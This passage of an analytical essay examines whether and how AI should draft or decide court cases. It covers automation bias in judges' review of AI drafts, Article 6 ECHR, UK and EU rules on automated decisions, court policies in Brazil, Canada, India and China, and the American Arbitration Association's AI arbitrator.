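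The judge cannot tell from the draft or the summary that the builder's text had two meanings. As with the burglar's dying parent, she would find what is missing only in the original papers, so she cannot carry out Sumption's check from a summary.

One way to protect the judge's own view is to require her to form it before she sees the AI's. According to Minnesota Lawyer (2026), Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, sometimes has AI draft a ruling in an area of law he knows well, but only after he has decided on his judgment. A 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos supports the general idea. They tested several ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's advice on healthier ingredients for a meal, including having them decide first. These methods reduced reliance on bad advice more than explaining the advice did. Participants tended to dislike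 the methods that worked best, so some judges might skip the step. Requiring judges to save a short note of their provisional view before the system releases the draft would make it harder to skip.

Pointing the judge to the original text also seems to help. Worledge and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 206 law students in which AI summaries of legal complaints saved no time and did not improve the work. AI that highlighted passages in the complaints cut the time by 30 per cent with no measurable loss of quality. This suggests that in the roof case the AI should show the judge the builder's words and leave her to interpret them. The AI may still fail to highlight a relevant passage, but the judge can see the rest of the page.

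Training can change what judges ask AI to do. In Pakistan, the judges with specific training used JudgeGPT more, but asked it less often to write whole texts and more often to improve or summarise existing ones. Mehmood and colleagues did not test whether this made judges better at noticing a wrong draft.

A judge could also ask for two drafts, one for each side. In 2000 Thomas Mussweiler and colleagues found that car experts were less affected by a misleading price when they had to think of reasons why it might be wrong, though the effect did not disappear. An AI writing the homeowner's draft would have to look for his best points, and might find the text message. But if both drafts were based on the same faulty summary, neither would include the message.

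Courts could borrow a method from airport security, where software adds fake images of weapons to X-rays to keep screeners alert. A court could plant errors in some of the AI's drafts, count how many the judges caught, and remove the rest before any judgment was issued. Judges might find this insulting, but it would replace the assumptions in the 1,000-decisions table with measurements. It would also give Parliament and the public better evidence of human control than a judge's signature does.

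## Does the law require a human judge?

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone the right to a fair and public hearing, without undue delay, before an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law". The governments that signed the Convention in 1950 did not specify that the tribunal must be human, presumably because nobody imagined any other kind. Courts in the UK apply Article 6 through the Human Rights Act 1998.

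Article 6 covers criminal charges and disputes about civil rights and obligations, so it protects the burglar, Ella's parents and the homeowner with the leaking roof. But the European Court of Human Rights has held that it does not generally cover ordinary tax disputes or decisions on whether a foreigner may stay in the country. Judge McNall's tax case and most asylum appeals therefore fall outside it, although English common law separately requires a fair hearing. The government is a party to many cases in the tax and immigration tribunals, so these are some of the places where ministers might be most tempted to use machine-made decisions, and Article 6 offers little protection there.

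### Could an AI be an independent and impartial tribunal?

The Strasbourg court does not seem to have ruled on this, so the answer has to come from what it has decided about people.

The European Court of Human Rights describes a tribunal as a body that decides questions by applying rules of law, follows a set procedure and gives binding decisions. An AI could do all of that. But *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v Iceland* (2020) added a requirement. A minister had put four people on a new appeal court ahead of candidates whom experts had ranked higher, and the Strasbourg court held that a tribunal must consist of judges chosen on merit, with technical competence and moral integrity. Tests could establish an AI's competence. Integrity is harder to establish. A machine can't take a bribe, but it would be odd to call it honest for that reason. The case was about human appointments, though, and the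 court did not have to consider a machine.

**Established by law** is the easiest requirement to meet, since Parliament could pass an Act setting up an AI tribunal. The requirement also covers who sits in a particular case. If a supplier updated the model during a hearing, the losing side could ask whether the law had authorised the new version to decide.

To judge whether a tribunal is independent, the Strasbourg court looks at how its members get their jobs, how long they serve, what protects them from outside pressure, and whether they appear independent. In *Findlay v United Kingdom* (1997) a court martial failed this test because the officer who played a central part in the prosecution had also appointed its members, who were his subordinates. An AI that the government had bought and could alter would have a similar problem hearing a benefits appeal against the government. An AI that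 judges controlled, and that nobody could change without their approval, would have a better claim to independence.

**Impartial** means free from prejudice or bias. The court asks whether the judge was actually biased and whether there were enough safeguards to remove any legitimate doubt. An AI has no family ties to the litigants, but some models have changed their decision when the order of the arguments changed. A litigant whose argument came second would have a legitimate reason to doubt such a model's impartiality.

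Vos thinks an AI can "probably never" meet the test. In a speech at Durham University, which the judiciary published as *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2025), he argued that a machine can imitate independence, but that its training and programming always dictate its response. He also cited its inability to feel empathy or show mercy.

Vos told his Sydney audience in August 2026 that some people disagree with him, but he did not name them. He made one of their better arguments himself in his Durham speech, where he conceded that human judges are also products of their upbringing and education, and said he could see both sides. A critic could add that nothing in the words "independent and impartial" requires emotion, and that many people would expect a judge without emotions to be more impartial. The Strasbourg court also treats the Convention as a "living instrument", which it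 interprets in light of present-day conditions, so the assumptions of 1950 need not decide the question.

Vos's argument about control is stronger than his argument from emotion, because a judge can refuse to do what a minister wants and an AI can't refuse an update. But that problem comes from how AI systems are run today, and better arrangements might solve it. "Probably never" therefore seems too strong for the requirements of independence and impartiality. The requirement of moral integrity may be the larger obstacle.

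### A human appeal, and a human signature

An AI might lawfully decide some disputes even if it could never be a tribunal. Officials who are not independent tribunals already decide many questions about people's civil rights. In *Bryan v United Kingdom* (1995), for example, the Strasbourg court accepted a planning inspector's decision because the landowner could challenge it in the High Court. By the same reasoning, a machine could make the first decision in some areas if the loser could go to a human judge with enough power to correct it.

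The European Court of Human Rights has been stricter with ordinary courts. In *De Cubber v Belgium* (1984), one of the judges at a criminal trial had earlier investigated the defendant. Belgium argued that the appeal had put this right, but the court held that an ordinary criminal court must itself satisfy Article 6. So, a little oddly, Parliament might be safer setting up an automated claims service outside the courts, with a right to go to a judge afterwards, than replacing a judge with the same software.

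Vos also raised the concern that if a machine cannot be a tribunal, Article 6 may be breached whenever machine learning informs a judicial decision. This seems too broad, because judges also rely on expert witnesses, who are not tribunals either. *Chevrol v France* (2003) suggests a narrower rule. A French court had to decide whether Algeria was honouring a treaty on professional qualifications. It asked the foreign ministry and treated the answer as binding. The European Court of Human Rights found a breach of Article 6, because the French court had given up its power to examine a fact that decided the case.

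A judge would have the same difficulty if she treated an AI's recommendation as binding, even with her name on the judgment, but not if she could reject it and really considered doing so. In the case of the 1,000 drafts, a losing party would struggle to prove which she had done unless the court recorded how long she spent on each draft.

### UK law on automated decisions

Until February 2026, UK data protection law gave people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that had legal or similarly significant effects on them. The rule, reproduced in the law firm Fieldfisher's *Article 22*, had exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that domestic law authorised with suitable safeguards. Vos still described this as the UK position in a footnote to his August 2026 lecture, six months after the rule had changed.

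Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. Written evidence to the bill committee, published by UK Parliament, had included the objection that the bill took away an existing right except where sensitive data was involved.

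The new rules apply to "significant" decisions, meaning those with a legal or similarly significant effect, that are made without "meaningful human involvement". Whoever is responsible for the decision must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. If a machine ordered the homeowner to pay £20,000, he would be entitled to all four safeguards. A company would not, because data protection law protects only living individuals.

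Decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions, face tighter limits. A machine may make one alone only if the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data behind it, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. These limits would matter in asylum cases, which often depend on the claimant's religion or politics.

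The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets parallel rules for criminal law enforcement, which cover only decisions with adverse effects. Authorities can skip the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement, if both Houses of Parliament approve. They could in principle specify whether a one-minute check is enough. Such a regulation would settle the question only for data protection, and a court could still find that the judge had not given the litigant the hearing that Article 6 requires.

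### Do these rules reach the courts?

Under the wording of the legislation, a court that issued a machine-made decision about an individual would seem to owe that person the four safeguards, though no court appears to have tested this reading. The *Data Protection Act 2018* exempts judges and courts acting judicially from a list of data protection rights. The list includes the rights to see, correct and erase one's data and to object to its use, but it did not include Article 22. The schedule of consequential amendments in the 2025 Act did not add the new articles to the list.

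These rules would be awkward to enforce because the Information Commissioner, who normally enforces data protection law, has no role in supervising courts when they act judicially (Part 5 of the 2018 Act). A dissatisfied litigant would have to ask one court to find that another had broken them.

The same exemption affects judges who use AI today. After *VP Evans*, McGurk expected litigants to claim a right to see a judge's AI summary. They can't get it through an ordinary request for their personal data, because the exemption removes the right of access. Judges are also unlikely to lose the exemption on a technicality. Trowers & Hamlins' *UK GDPR and the judicial exemption* (2023) reports that the High Court interpreted it broadly in what the firm understood to be the first decision on the point.

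### What Parliament would have to change

Removing the old right against automated decisions did not give any court the power to make them. The Senior Courts Act 1981, the County Courts Act 1984 and the Tribunals, Courts and Enforcement Act 2007 set out who may exercise the powers of the various courts and tribunals. The law on judicial office presupposes that these are people, since they need qualifications or experience, swear an oath and retire at 75.

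Vos says that taking away the right to a human judicial decision would "incontrovertibly require legislation". He must be right, because Parliament had to legislate in 2018 before the courts could give their own staff a wider range of judicial functions. The courts can hardly give those functions to software without an Act.

An Act allowing AI judges would need to specify which cases the AI could decide, who controlled it, how the parties would present their evidence and arguments, and whether the loser could appeal to a human. It would also have to amend the laws on who may sit as a judge. The judiciary could not make these changes by rewriting its guidance or position statement, and court rules alone would not be enough.

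Parliament has already provided for convictions without a human judge in some minor cases. The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 allows "automatic online conviction" for certain offences that do not carry a prison sentence. Ministers' examples were fare-dodging and fishing without a licence. An adult who pleads guilty online and accepts the procedure is convicted and given a fixed penalty without a magistrate considering the case. A magistrates' court can set the conviction aside if it is unjust.

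This decision is machine-made in the sense that no human decides the case, but it doesn't require AI, because the defendant has admitted the offence and Parliament has fixed the rules for the penalty, leaving nothing to weigh. Parliament might take a similar approach to AI, with a short list of cases, an opt-in and a human remedy. But the example is little help in working out whether an Act could hand Ella's case to an AI.

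If Parliament passed an Act that plainly breached Article 6, British courts could not strike it down. They would first try to interpret it compatibly with the Convention. If that proved impossible, the higher courts could declare it incompatible, but the Act would remain in force. The losing party could then complain to the European Court of Human Rights. Parliament can therefore authorise machine judges under domestic law even if Vos is right about Article 6, although the UK would risk breaking its obligations under the Convention.

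### Would consent be enough?

Consent would probably be enough in arbitration, where the parties choose a private decision-maker instead of a court. Vos sees no reason in principle why competent commercial parties could not agree to have a machine decide their dispute, although he expects some challenges to enforcement on public policy grounds. The Arbitration Act 1996 may also cause difficulty, because it makes an arbitrator's authority personal and ends it on the arbitrator's death, which suggests that its drafters had a person in mind.

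Under the present law, parties cannot give a court powers that Parliament has not given it, so the County Court could not let Copilot decide the case even if the builder and the homeowner both agreed. They could make a contract to accept Copilot's answer, and a judge might later enforce that contract, but the answer would still not be a court judgment.

Consent would matter more once Parliament had legislated. The Strasbourg court allows people to waive some of their Article 6 rights if they do so freely and unequivocally. In *Mutu and Pechstein v Switzerland* (2018) it held that the speed skater Claudia Pechstein had not freely accepted arbitration, because she could not compete professionally without it. A litigant offered a machine's ruling today or a judge's in three years might likewise argue that they had not freely consented to the machine.

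### The EU AI Act

The European Union regulates AI tools for judges more closely than the UK does, but it has not banned machines from advising judges. Its AI Act classes some uses of AI as "high-risk", which brings duties such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the category includes systems meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to the facts. Recital 61, in the Act's explanatory preamble, gives the risks of bias, error and opacity as reasons for this classification. It also says that AI may support judges but that final decisions must remain a human activity. Recitals guide interpretation but do not create prohibitions by themselves.

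*Administration of justice and democratic processes*, on the European Commission's advice site (the AI Act Service Desk), explains where the Commission draws the line. Some of its examples closely resemble the uses of AI in English courts.

| What the system does | How the Commission treats it |
|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment or its reasons | High-risk |
| Drafts decisions in small claims | High-risk |
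| Picks laws and precedents to fit the facts and suggests how they apply | High-risk |
| Compares a judge's finished draft with the file and lists factual points it may have missed | Exempt, if it does not suggest the answers |
| Proofreads a judgment without changing its content | Exempt |
| Puts documented events in date order without evaluating them | Outside the category |
| Transcribes a hearing | Outside the category |
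| Anonymises a judgment | Outside the category |

The Commission would probably exempt Birss's habit of checking his finished judgments for inconsistencies with AI. McNall's summaries are a less clear case, because the AI Act Service Desk warns that transcription software might become high-risk if it also summarised a hearing or selected the key arguments. By that reasoning, software could file the builder's text message without becoming high-risk, but might become high-risk if it summarised the message. The message lost one of its two meanings when it was summarised.

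Involving a human judge does not take an AI system out of the high-risk category, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*. The supplier of a tool for drafting judgments is not exempt from the duties for high-risk systems just because a judge signs every judgment.

Criminal courts may face additional rules because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat them as law enforcement authorities as well as judicial ones. The Act's rules on software that predicts reoffending or evaluates the reliability of evidence could therefore also apply to them. The Commission adds that other EU or national law may still forbid a system classified as high-risk. It published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use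 case a high risk AI system* (2026).

Article 14 of the Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the English position statement's "review, verify and approve" does not mention. But knowing about automation bias does not necessarily prevent it, and Article 14 sets no minimum time for reviewing each draft, so a court could meet the design requirements while giving its judges four minutes a case.

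These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, published on the EU's law site EUR-Lex, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in this part of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, confirms the new date. The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards were not ready. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared.

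Under the amended rules on EUR-Lex, a supplier that lawfully puts a system on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. This gives suppliers a reason to launch court software early and then avoid major changes. The original Act limited that advantage for systems meant for public authorities, which had to comply by August 2030 even if their design hadn't changed.

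The EU's AI Act does not govern English courts. The EU also still has the original Article 22 of the GDPR, which the UK has replaced, so someone in France or Estonia keeps a general right not to be subject to a purely automated decision. The exceptions include decisions authorised by national law.

### Court rules in Brazil, Canada and India

Brazil has an unusually strong reason to want AI in its courts. It has a backlog of about 80 million cases, and its judges give an average of nine decisions each working day, according to a study cited by Briggs. Its National Council of Justice regulated the technology in Resolution 615 of March 2025, which forbids systems whose results humans cannot review, or that leave users wholly dependent on the system's proposals.

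Judges in Brazil may use language models, including to help with drafting, but the rules give strong preference to tools that the courts provide. Briggs explains that judges must complete training first. They may also use a model they subscribe to privately, but they are then personally responsible for the resulting decision and generally may not give the model confidential documents. Brazilian courts must keep an automatic record of AI use. This record could help show whether a judge had really reviewed a draft, but only if it included how long she spent on it and what she changed.

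Canada's rules rely more on the judges themselves. Under the Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines of September 2024, judges may not delegate their decisions to anyone or anything, whether a law clerk or a computer program. The guidelines allow AI as an aid and leave individual courts to decide how to use it. In December 2023, the Federal Court had made a more limited promise not to use AI to make its judgments and orders without first consulting the public. The court could still use AI this way if the public supported it, which fits Briggs's view that the decision belongs to voters.

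In India, the High Court of Kerala adopted one of the strictest policies in July 2025, for the district courts it supervises. Judges there may never use AI to reach findings, grant remedies or decide cases. They may use approved tools for administrative and supporting work, but must check the results. Each court must keep a detailed record of every use, including the tool and how a human verified its output. Breaches of the policy can lead to disciplinary action. In England and Wales, by contrast, McNall disclosed his use of Copilot voluntarily.

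Brazil and Kerala both require courts to record the use of AI, although Brazil allows much more of it. A country could therefore require such records before deciding how much AI its judges should use. Someone independent of the court would still need to read them, since records that only the court can see do little to reassure a litigant who doubts that anyone read her file.

### Reports of robot judges in Estonia and China

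Estonia's reputation for robot judges comes largely from a 2019 article in *Wired*, which reported that the justice ministry wanted an AI to decide small claims of up to €7,000. In February 2022 the ministry published a denial, saying that it was not developing an AI to replace human judges and had never had such a project. It was looking for ways to automate procedural steps.

China uses far more AI in its courts, but reports of machine judges there should also be read carefully. News stories in 2019 described "virtual judges" in Hangzhou's internet court, animated figures on screen that asked the parties routine questions. Human judges watched the proceedings and made the major rulings. Vos likewise says the Chinese model for criminal sentencing keeps a human in the loop.

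China's Supreme People's Court set out a rule in December 2022 that AI may not decide cases in place of judges, however far the technology advances. Its output is for reference only, and judges may choose whether to use it and may stop at any time. As written, the rule is closer to Sumption's "never" than the English judiciary's position, which is open to review. But judges in Shenzhen, where the courts use a language model in almost every civil case, may find it hard to exercise their right to stop using it.

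## Which cases, if any, should AI decide?

Parliament could let AI decide some kinds of case and keep judges for the rest. Several senior figures in the English legal system accept this in principle or think it worth discussing, although they differ on which cases AI should decide. Sumption would not let AI decide any case, because he thinks a judge's work "can never be impersonal" (quoted in Irish Legal News).

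### Positions short of "never"

Sumption's rule has the practical advantage that nobody can relax it gradually. A government that had let AI decide parking disputes could cite its success there when proposing to add small debts, and later larger ones. Lord Reed, the president of the Supreme Court, also has reservations about AI deciding cases, according to Legal Cheek's *Supreme Court president raises alarm over AI deciding legal cases* (2026). But the rule is hard to defend for minor disputes, such as one over a second-hand kettle, when both sides mostly want a quick answer.

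Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, a High Court judge, told a London conference in June 2026 that there was "definitely scope" for AI to decide simple cases such as traffic or parking disputes, as Janes reported in *High Court Judge Says AI Could Be Used In Simple Cases* (2026). These disputes keep raising the same few questions, and the penalty is usually fixed. But someone has to examine a case properly to know whether it is simple. Rafal Goral fought a £100 parking charge for three years and won, using ChatGPT as his lawyer. He had broken the parking company's rules because he had to queue to pay, according to LADbible's *Man wins £100 parking fine battle after three years by using ChatGPT* (2026). An AI that applied rules as rigidly as the models in Katz and Zamir's experiments might have ruled against him.

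Vos told his Sydney audience in August 2026 that the rule of law requires courts to resist machine-made decisions unless the parties give their "fully informed consent". This condition respects people's freedom to run their own disputes, and nobody loses a human judge against their will. But in his April 2026 speech, published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, Vos said he expects the parties' acceptance to "rapidly become automatic" once they see how much time and money a machine saves. People also accept website cookies automatically, and few could say what they agreed to, so automatic acceptance may not be fully informed.

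Briggs thinks judges are the wrong people to decide whether machines should replace them. He calls this a "democratic question", because the public lives with the rulings and pays for the judges. He guesses that the average taxpayer would let a robot settle a dispute about a kettle bought on eBay, but would want a human if they could lose their liberty, home, access to their children or all their money. He bases this on conversations he had while reviewing the civil courts ten years ago, and he thinks the line between the two kinds of case may move.

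Leaving the decision to the public has a serious drawback, because a majority can vote for cheap justice for other people. Most voters will never claim asylum or appeal against the refusal of a disability benefit, so they might hand those cases to a machine while keeping human judges for their own divorces. A vote also would not solve a problem Briggs raises, that a few large companies, most of them American, own the main AI systems. Judges swear an oath and lawyers answer to a regulator, but he points out that these companies owe the UK no loyalty, and he thinks any regulation of them might have to start from nothing.

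Sarah Sackman, the courts minister, has raised the question without answering it. The Law Society of Ireland's *British minister wants debate on AI judgments* (2025) reports that she told the International Bar Association's conference in Toronto in November 2025 that she was "pretty sure" machines would be able to decide cases. She said the important questions were whether they should and what people might lose. She asked her audience to imagine AI decisions becoming the norm in perhaps ten years, and to consider which decisions should stay with humans, and why. It makes sense to ask before anyone has built the systems. If the question stays open, officials may answer it gradually through what they buy. Her September 2026 speech to City lawyers, as Rose reported it, dealt with tools for judges, not machines that replace them.

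### Four ways to draw the line

These positions rely on four tests: what is at stake, whether the parties consent, how much the question depends on calculation, and whether the loser can appeal to a human judge. Each test has some merit but would give bad results if Parliament used it alone.

One test is to let AI decide cases where little is at stake, because procedure should be proportionate to the stakes. In *Justice for all, justice for the accused*, a speech at the Old Bailey, Vos (2026) said that most people are content with a "rougher and readier" solution to a dispute about £50 than to one about millions. But the sum in dispute is a poor guide to how much a case matters to someone. A £100 penalty that only annoys one driver can take a week's food money from another. An unpaid court judgment for a small debt can stay on a public register for six years and make it hard to get a mortgage.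 Judging the stakes one case at a time also misses the total cost of a repeated error. If an AI misread the same parking rule in 100,000 cases worth £100 each, drivers would lose £10 million.

Consent to an AI ruling means little if the alternative is bad enough. Guy and Tomlinson (2026) note in *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* that tribunals hearing appeals against government decisions have record backlogs. A woman who has lost her disability benefit may accept an AI ruling next week because she can't pay the rent while she waits for a judge. Her opponent is the government, which also funds the tribunal. It would save money if she chose AI, and it is partly responsible for the delay that pushes her to do so.

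Requiring consent can also give a veto to a party who benefits from delay. An insurer that owes money for a broken leg may prefer a two-year wait, and could refuse to let the machine decide for that reason alone. Courts could make consent more meaningful by asking for it only after the dispute has begun, explaining what the machine gets wrong, and guaranteeing that anyone who refuses will see a judge within a few months, though that guarantee would be expensive.

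Sackman thought AI might one day calculate damages more accurately than a judge, and Vos has made injury damages his main example. In an October 2025 speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, he said nobody could really tell him why AI should not assess them. He argued that AI would take a couple of minutes, while the wait for a judge might be two years. In August he added share valuations, which courts sometimes need when shareholders in a small company are in dispute.

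However, the calculation usually comes at the end of a case, after someone has decided the facts it depends on. A model can look up awards for a broken leg, but first someone has to decide whether the claimant is exaggerating the injury. And if a question is pure calculation, courts may not need AI to answer it. Since 2021 a government tariff has set compensation for most whiplash injuries from road accidents in England and Wales according to how long the symptoms last, so a court can read the figure off a table.

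If a machine decided cases first and a judge heard only the appeals, judges would save time and losers could still get a human decision. If one loser in ten appealed, judges would hear 100 of every 1,000 cases. Vos has raised this option but thinks it leaves open where to draw the lines. He has also asked whether every case should keep a final appeal to a human.

The weakness of this test is that people who have wrongly lost may be too tired, ill or short of money to appeal, or may be convinced that the computer must be right. Civil appeals are also usually limited to reviewing the first decision, so the appeal judge does not normally hear the evidence again. If the machine had misunderstood a witness, such a review might never correct the mistake. The first appeal from a machine's decision would therefore need to be a fresh hearing.

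Successful appeals can also leave the underlying fault in place. In the 2010s the Australian government used an automated calculation, with no AI involved, to demand repayment of welfare benefits. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard the appeals, ruled in several cases that the method had no proper legal basis. The government did not challenge his rulings but kept using the method on other people until 2019. It later agreed to refund about A$720 million.

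Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor in Sydney, starts with the machine rather than the type of case. According to UNSW's *Judging AI use in our courts and tribunals* (2026), she would consider its outputs, outcomes and processes before letting it decide anything. A check like this has to come before any of the four tests, because a bad machine shouldn't decide even a small dispute between willing parties. Vos points out that in most countries nobody has yet built the specialised models that courts would need, or tested them for reliability and bias.

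### Five cases

The table applies Sumption's position and the four tests to five cases. "AI" means a machine could decide the case on that test, and "judge" means it should not.

| Case | Sumption | Stakes | Consent | Calculation | Appeal to a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund for a second-hand kettle | Judge, if it reaches a court | AI | AI, if buyer and seller agree | AI for the sum, but not for who broke the kettle | AI, though few people would bother to appeal |
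| Parking penalty | Judge | AI | AI, if the driver agrees | AI, unless the driver has an excuse | AI, since a refund corrects a mistake |
| Damages for a broken leg | Judge | AI if the leg heals, judge if the claimant can't work again | AI, if both sides agree | AI for the pain, less clearly for future earnings | AI, since a later payment corrects most mistakes |
| Eviction from a home | Judge | Judge | AI, but only if the tenant has a real choice | AI for serious rent arrears, otherwise judge | AI, but only if the tenant can stay until the appeal |
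| Prison sentence | Judge | Judge | Doubtful, since the victim and the public have not agreed | Judge | Judge, since nobody can give back time served |

People disagree most sharply about eviction. In England, a private landlord can usually evict a tenant who owes at least three months' rent, and if the landlord proves the arrears, the court must order the tenant to leave. Because the judge has no discretion to be merciful, the decision seems simple enough for a machine, but it can leave someone homeless. In *Innovations in the Housing Sector* (2025), Vos said he was sure that many property disputes could suit machines, and left it to society to discuss whether people would want a machine to decide their right to stay in their home.

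The arrears may also be less certain than they look. The court has to ignore rent that is missing only because a universal credit payment has not arrived, and a tenant with a leaking ceiling may have a claim against the landlord that reduces the debt. Many tenants don't know this and won't mention the ceiling unless somebody asks. A well-designed machine could ask too, and might do so more reliably than a judge with a long list of cases that morning. The better reason for a judge is that bailiffs will carry out the order by force, and a tenant who has to leave should be able to put her case to a person with the authority to stop the eviction.

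In broken-leg cases, the problem with having a machine calculate damages takes longer to appear. Vos cites a report by Le Club des Juristes, a French legal think tank, which treats injury damages as largely a mechanical exercise once the machine has all the recent awards. That is true only while people still decide what the awards should be. In *Heil v Rankin* (2000), the Court of Appeal concluded that compensation for the pain of serious injuries had fallen too low, and raised the highest awards by about a third. A model trained on the old awards would have kept repeating them. Vos has a similar worry about AI rulings, which he says would reflect "the state of intelligence at a given point in time". Courts could reduce this problem by sending a random share of injury claims to judges every year, so that the machine always has new human awards to follow.

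Vos has also asked whether a criminal should be able to choose a machine's sentence over a judge's. An offender who knew how each usually dealt with burglary would pick the more lenient. The victim and the public also have an interest in the sentence, but they would have no say in the choice. Consent suits disputes that affect only the people who agree, and a criminal case always affects others.

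In the kettle case, the low stakes that make a machine acceptable also make an appeal unlikely. Hardly anyone would spend an evening appealing over £20, so somebody would have to check a sample of the rulings. In parking cases, an adjudicator who finds a council's penalty lawful can still recommend that the council cancel it for compelling reasons, for instance because the driver had stopped to help someone who had collapsed. A court that gave these cases to AI would need to send drivers with an unusual excuse to a human.

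The tests work best together. A machine might reasonably decide a case if money can correct any mistake, both sides chose the machine after their dispute began, and the loser can get a cheap new hearing before a judge. That would cover the kettle, most parking penalties and perhaps the pain and suffering part of the broken-leg claim. It would exclude the eviction and the prison sentence. This result is close to Briggs's guess about public opinion.

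### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association already offers what sounds like a machine judge, an "AI arbitrator" for low-value, documents-only construction disputes. It takes only disputes between two parties, both of whom must opt in. Vos could not establish whether the limit on a dispute's value was $25,000 or $50,000. The association trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards, and it was the first tool from a major arbitration body to generate awards, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

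AAA-ICDR's *AI Arbitrator* describes the process. Each side submits its arguments, evidence and legal sources. The AI summarises them, and the parties check the summaries and correct any mistakes. The AI then produces an account of the whole case, with a timeline and the key issues, and the parties can comment on it.

A human arbitrator takes over at this stage. The AI summarises the key issues for the arbitrator to edit. It then analyses them, and the arbitrator can give it feedback. Finally, the AI drafts an award, and the arbitrator revises it where necessary and issues it. The parties never see the AI's analysis or its draft award.

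The dispute about the leaking roof would suit this process if it were in America. When the AI summarised the builder's text as a promise to settle the extra cost later, the homeowner would see the summary and could object that the builder had offered him the timber for nothing. English litigants get no such chance when a judge uses Copilot to summarise their documents. Courts could let them check the summaries without letting AI decide anything. But if the AI dropped the homeowner's point again in its analysis, he would not find out and would depend on the arbitrator to notice.

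AAA-ICDR reports that early cases finished 20 to 25 per cent faster than usual and cost at least 35 per cent less. These are the association's own figures for a product it sells, and it does not say how many cases they cover. It also does not report how often arbitrators changed the AI's draft, which would better measure their contribution. The time saving is smaller than one might expect from software that can draft an award in minutes. The parties' preparation and the arbitrator's review presumably take up most of the remaining time, which would support Sumption's modest expectations for courts.

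The name is misleading, since a human arbitrator has to approve every award. Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator*, a law firm's analysis, calls it a supervised process for a narrow set of disputes, "not a robot judge". The decisions are machine-assisted, provided the nine human arbitrators on the association's panel actually evaluate the cases themselves.

### What arbitration can show about courts

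Arbitration is still a useful place to experiment, because the people who take the risk have chosen it. If the association published how often its arbitrators rejected a draft, how often losers challenged the award, and whether they paid, courts would learn a lot about how well AI handles simple disputes decided on documents. They would also learn how many parties choose a human arbitrator over the AI even at a higher price, which would be better evidence of what people want than another survey.

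Results from AI arbitration would be much weaker evidence about people who had not chosen a machine. Businesses that opt into it probably trust the technology more than most, and both sides think their dispute is simple enough for it. A court has to take everyone, including people who are frightened or confused and opponents who refuse to answer letters. Arbitration is also usually private, so other people can't read the award to learn what the law requires of them. If the AI consistently undervalued one kind of building work, outsiders might never notice.

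Private arbitration also relies on the courts. In *AI in Arbitration* (2026), Vos said he was not unduly worried about parties choosing a machine, and that the bigger question was what would happen when the process goes wrong, "as it surely will". The losing party would then ask a court to set the award aside or refuse to enforce it, and a human judge would decide. A court system that had replaced its own judges would have no human judge to hear that challenge.

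Vos also expects contracts to include AI arbitration clauses, so people would agree to let a machine decide a dispute long before they had one. The homeowner might accept such a clause in the small print of the builder's quotation. Parliament already distrusts this kind of consent. Under the Arbitration Act 1996, an arbitration clause does not bind a consumer in a claim for £5,000 or less. Most people would give these small claims to a machine first, so Parliament would have to decide whether to keep this protection.

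### If the alternative is no hearing at all

For some people, a human judge is not a realistic option. The fees for suing over a £20 kettle could easily exceed its price, so the buyer will probably give up. More money for the courts would not change this much. Vos estimates that some 15 million people in England and Wales have a civil dispute every year, and no government will pay for enough judges to hear them all. Rose reported that Sir Colin Birss, Vos's successor as Master of the Rolls, has said he wants to think in the job about how to keep civil justice accessible to individuals and small businesses.

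Most of Sumption's reasons matter little to the buyer of the kettle, because no human judge will ever hear her claim. She won't get the empathy he values in a judge, or the human ruling he thinks would make a defeat easier to accept. She might reasonably prefer a machine that decides nine cases in ten correctly over a right to a human judge that she will never use.

Sumption could reply that the shortage of judges is a political choice, and that ministers who underfund the courts should not use the queues to justify replacing judges. This is a good reply in the cases of the benefit claimant and the injured worker, which a properly funded court could hear. But it does not help them this year, and Briggs doubts that taxpayers will pay for many more civil judges.

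Sumption has a better reply for the eviction and the prison sentence, where he can keep "never" even if the alternative is no hearing. When nobody hears the claim about the kettle or the broken leg, the person asking for help goes without. But a tenant stays in her home if nobody hears the landlord's claim for eviction, and the state can't lawfully send anyone to prison without a court. Delay can be very hard on an unpaid landlord or a victim of crime. But the hearing is there to protect the person who stands to lose a home or their freedom, so a shortage of judges is a poor reason to take that protection away.

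Sumption's argument allows a compromise for small claims, because he says that judging is an inherently human business, not that people need a judge to settle every disagreement. He could accept a free public service in which an AI read a buyer's and seller's messages about a kettle and proposed a result, as long as either of them could still go to court and nobody sent bailiffs until a human judge had considered the case. "Never" would then restrict only who may use the power of the state to enforce a decision. Many buyers and sellers would probably accept the AI's proposal.

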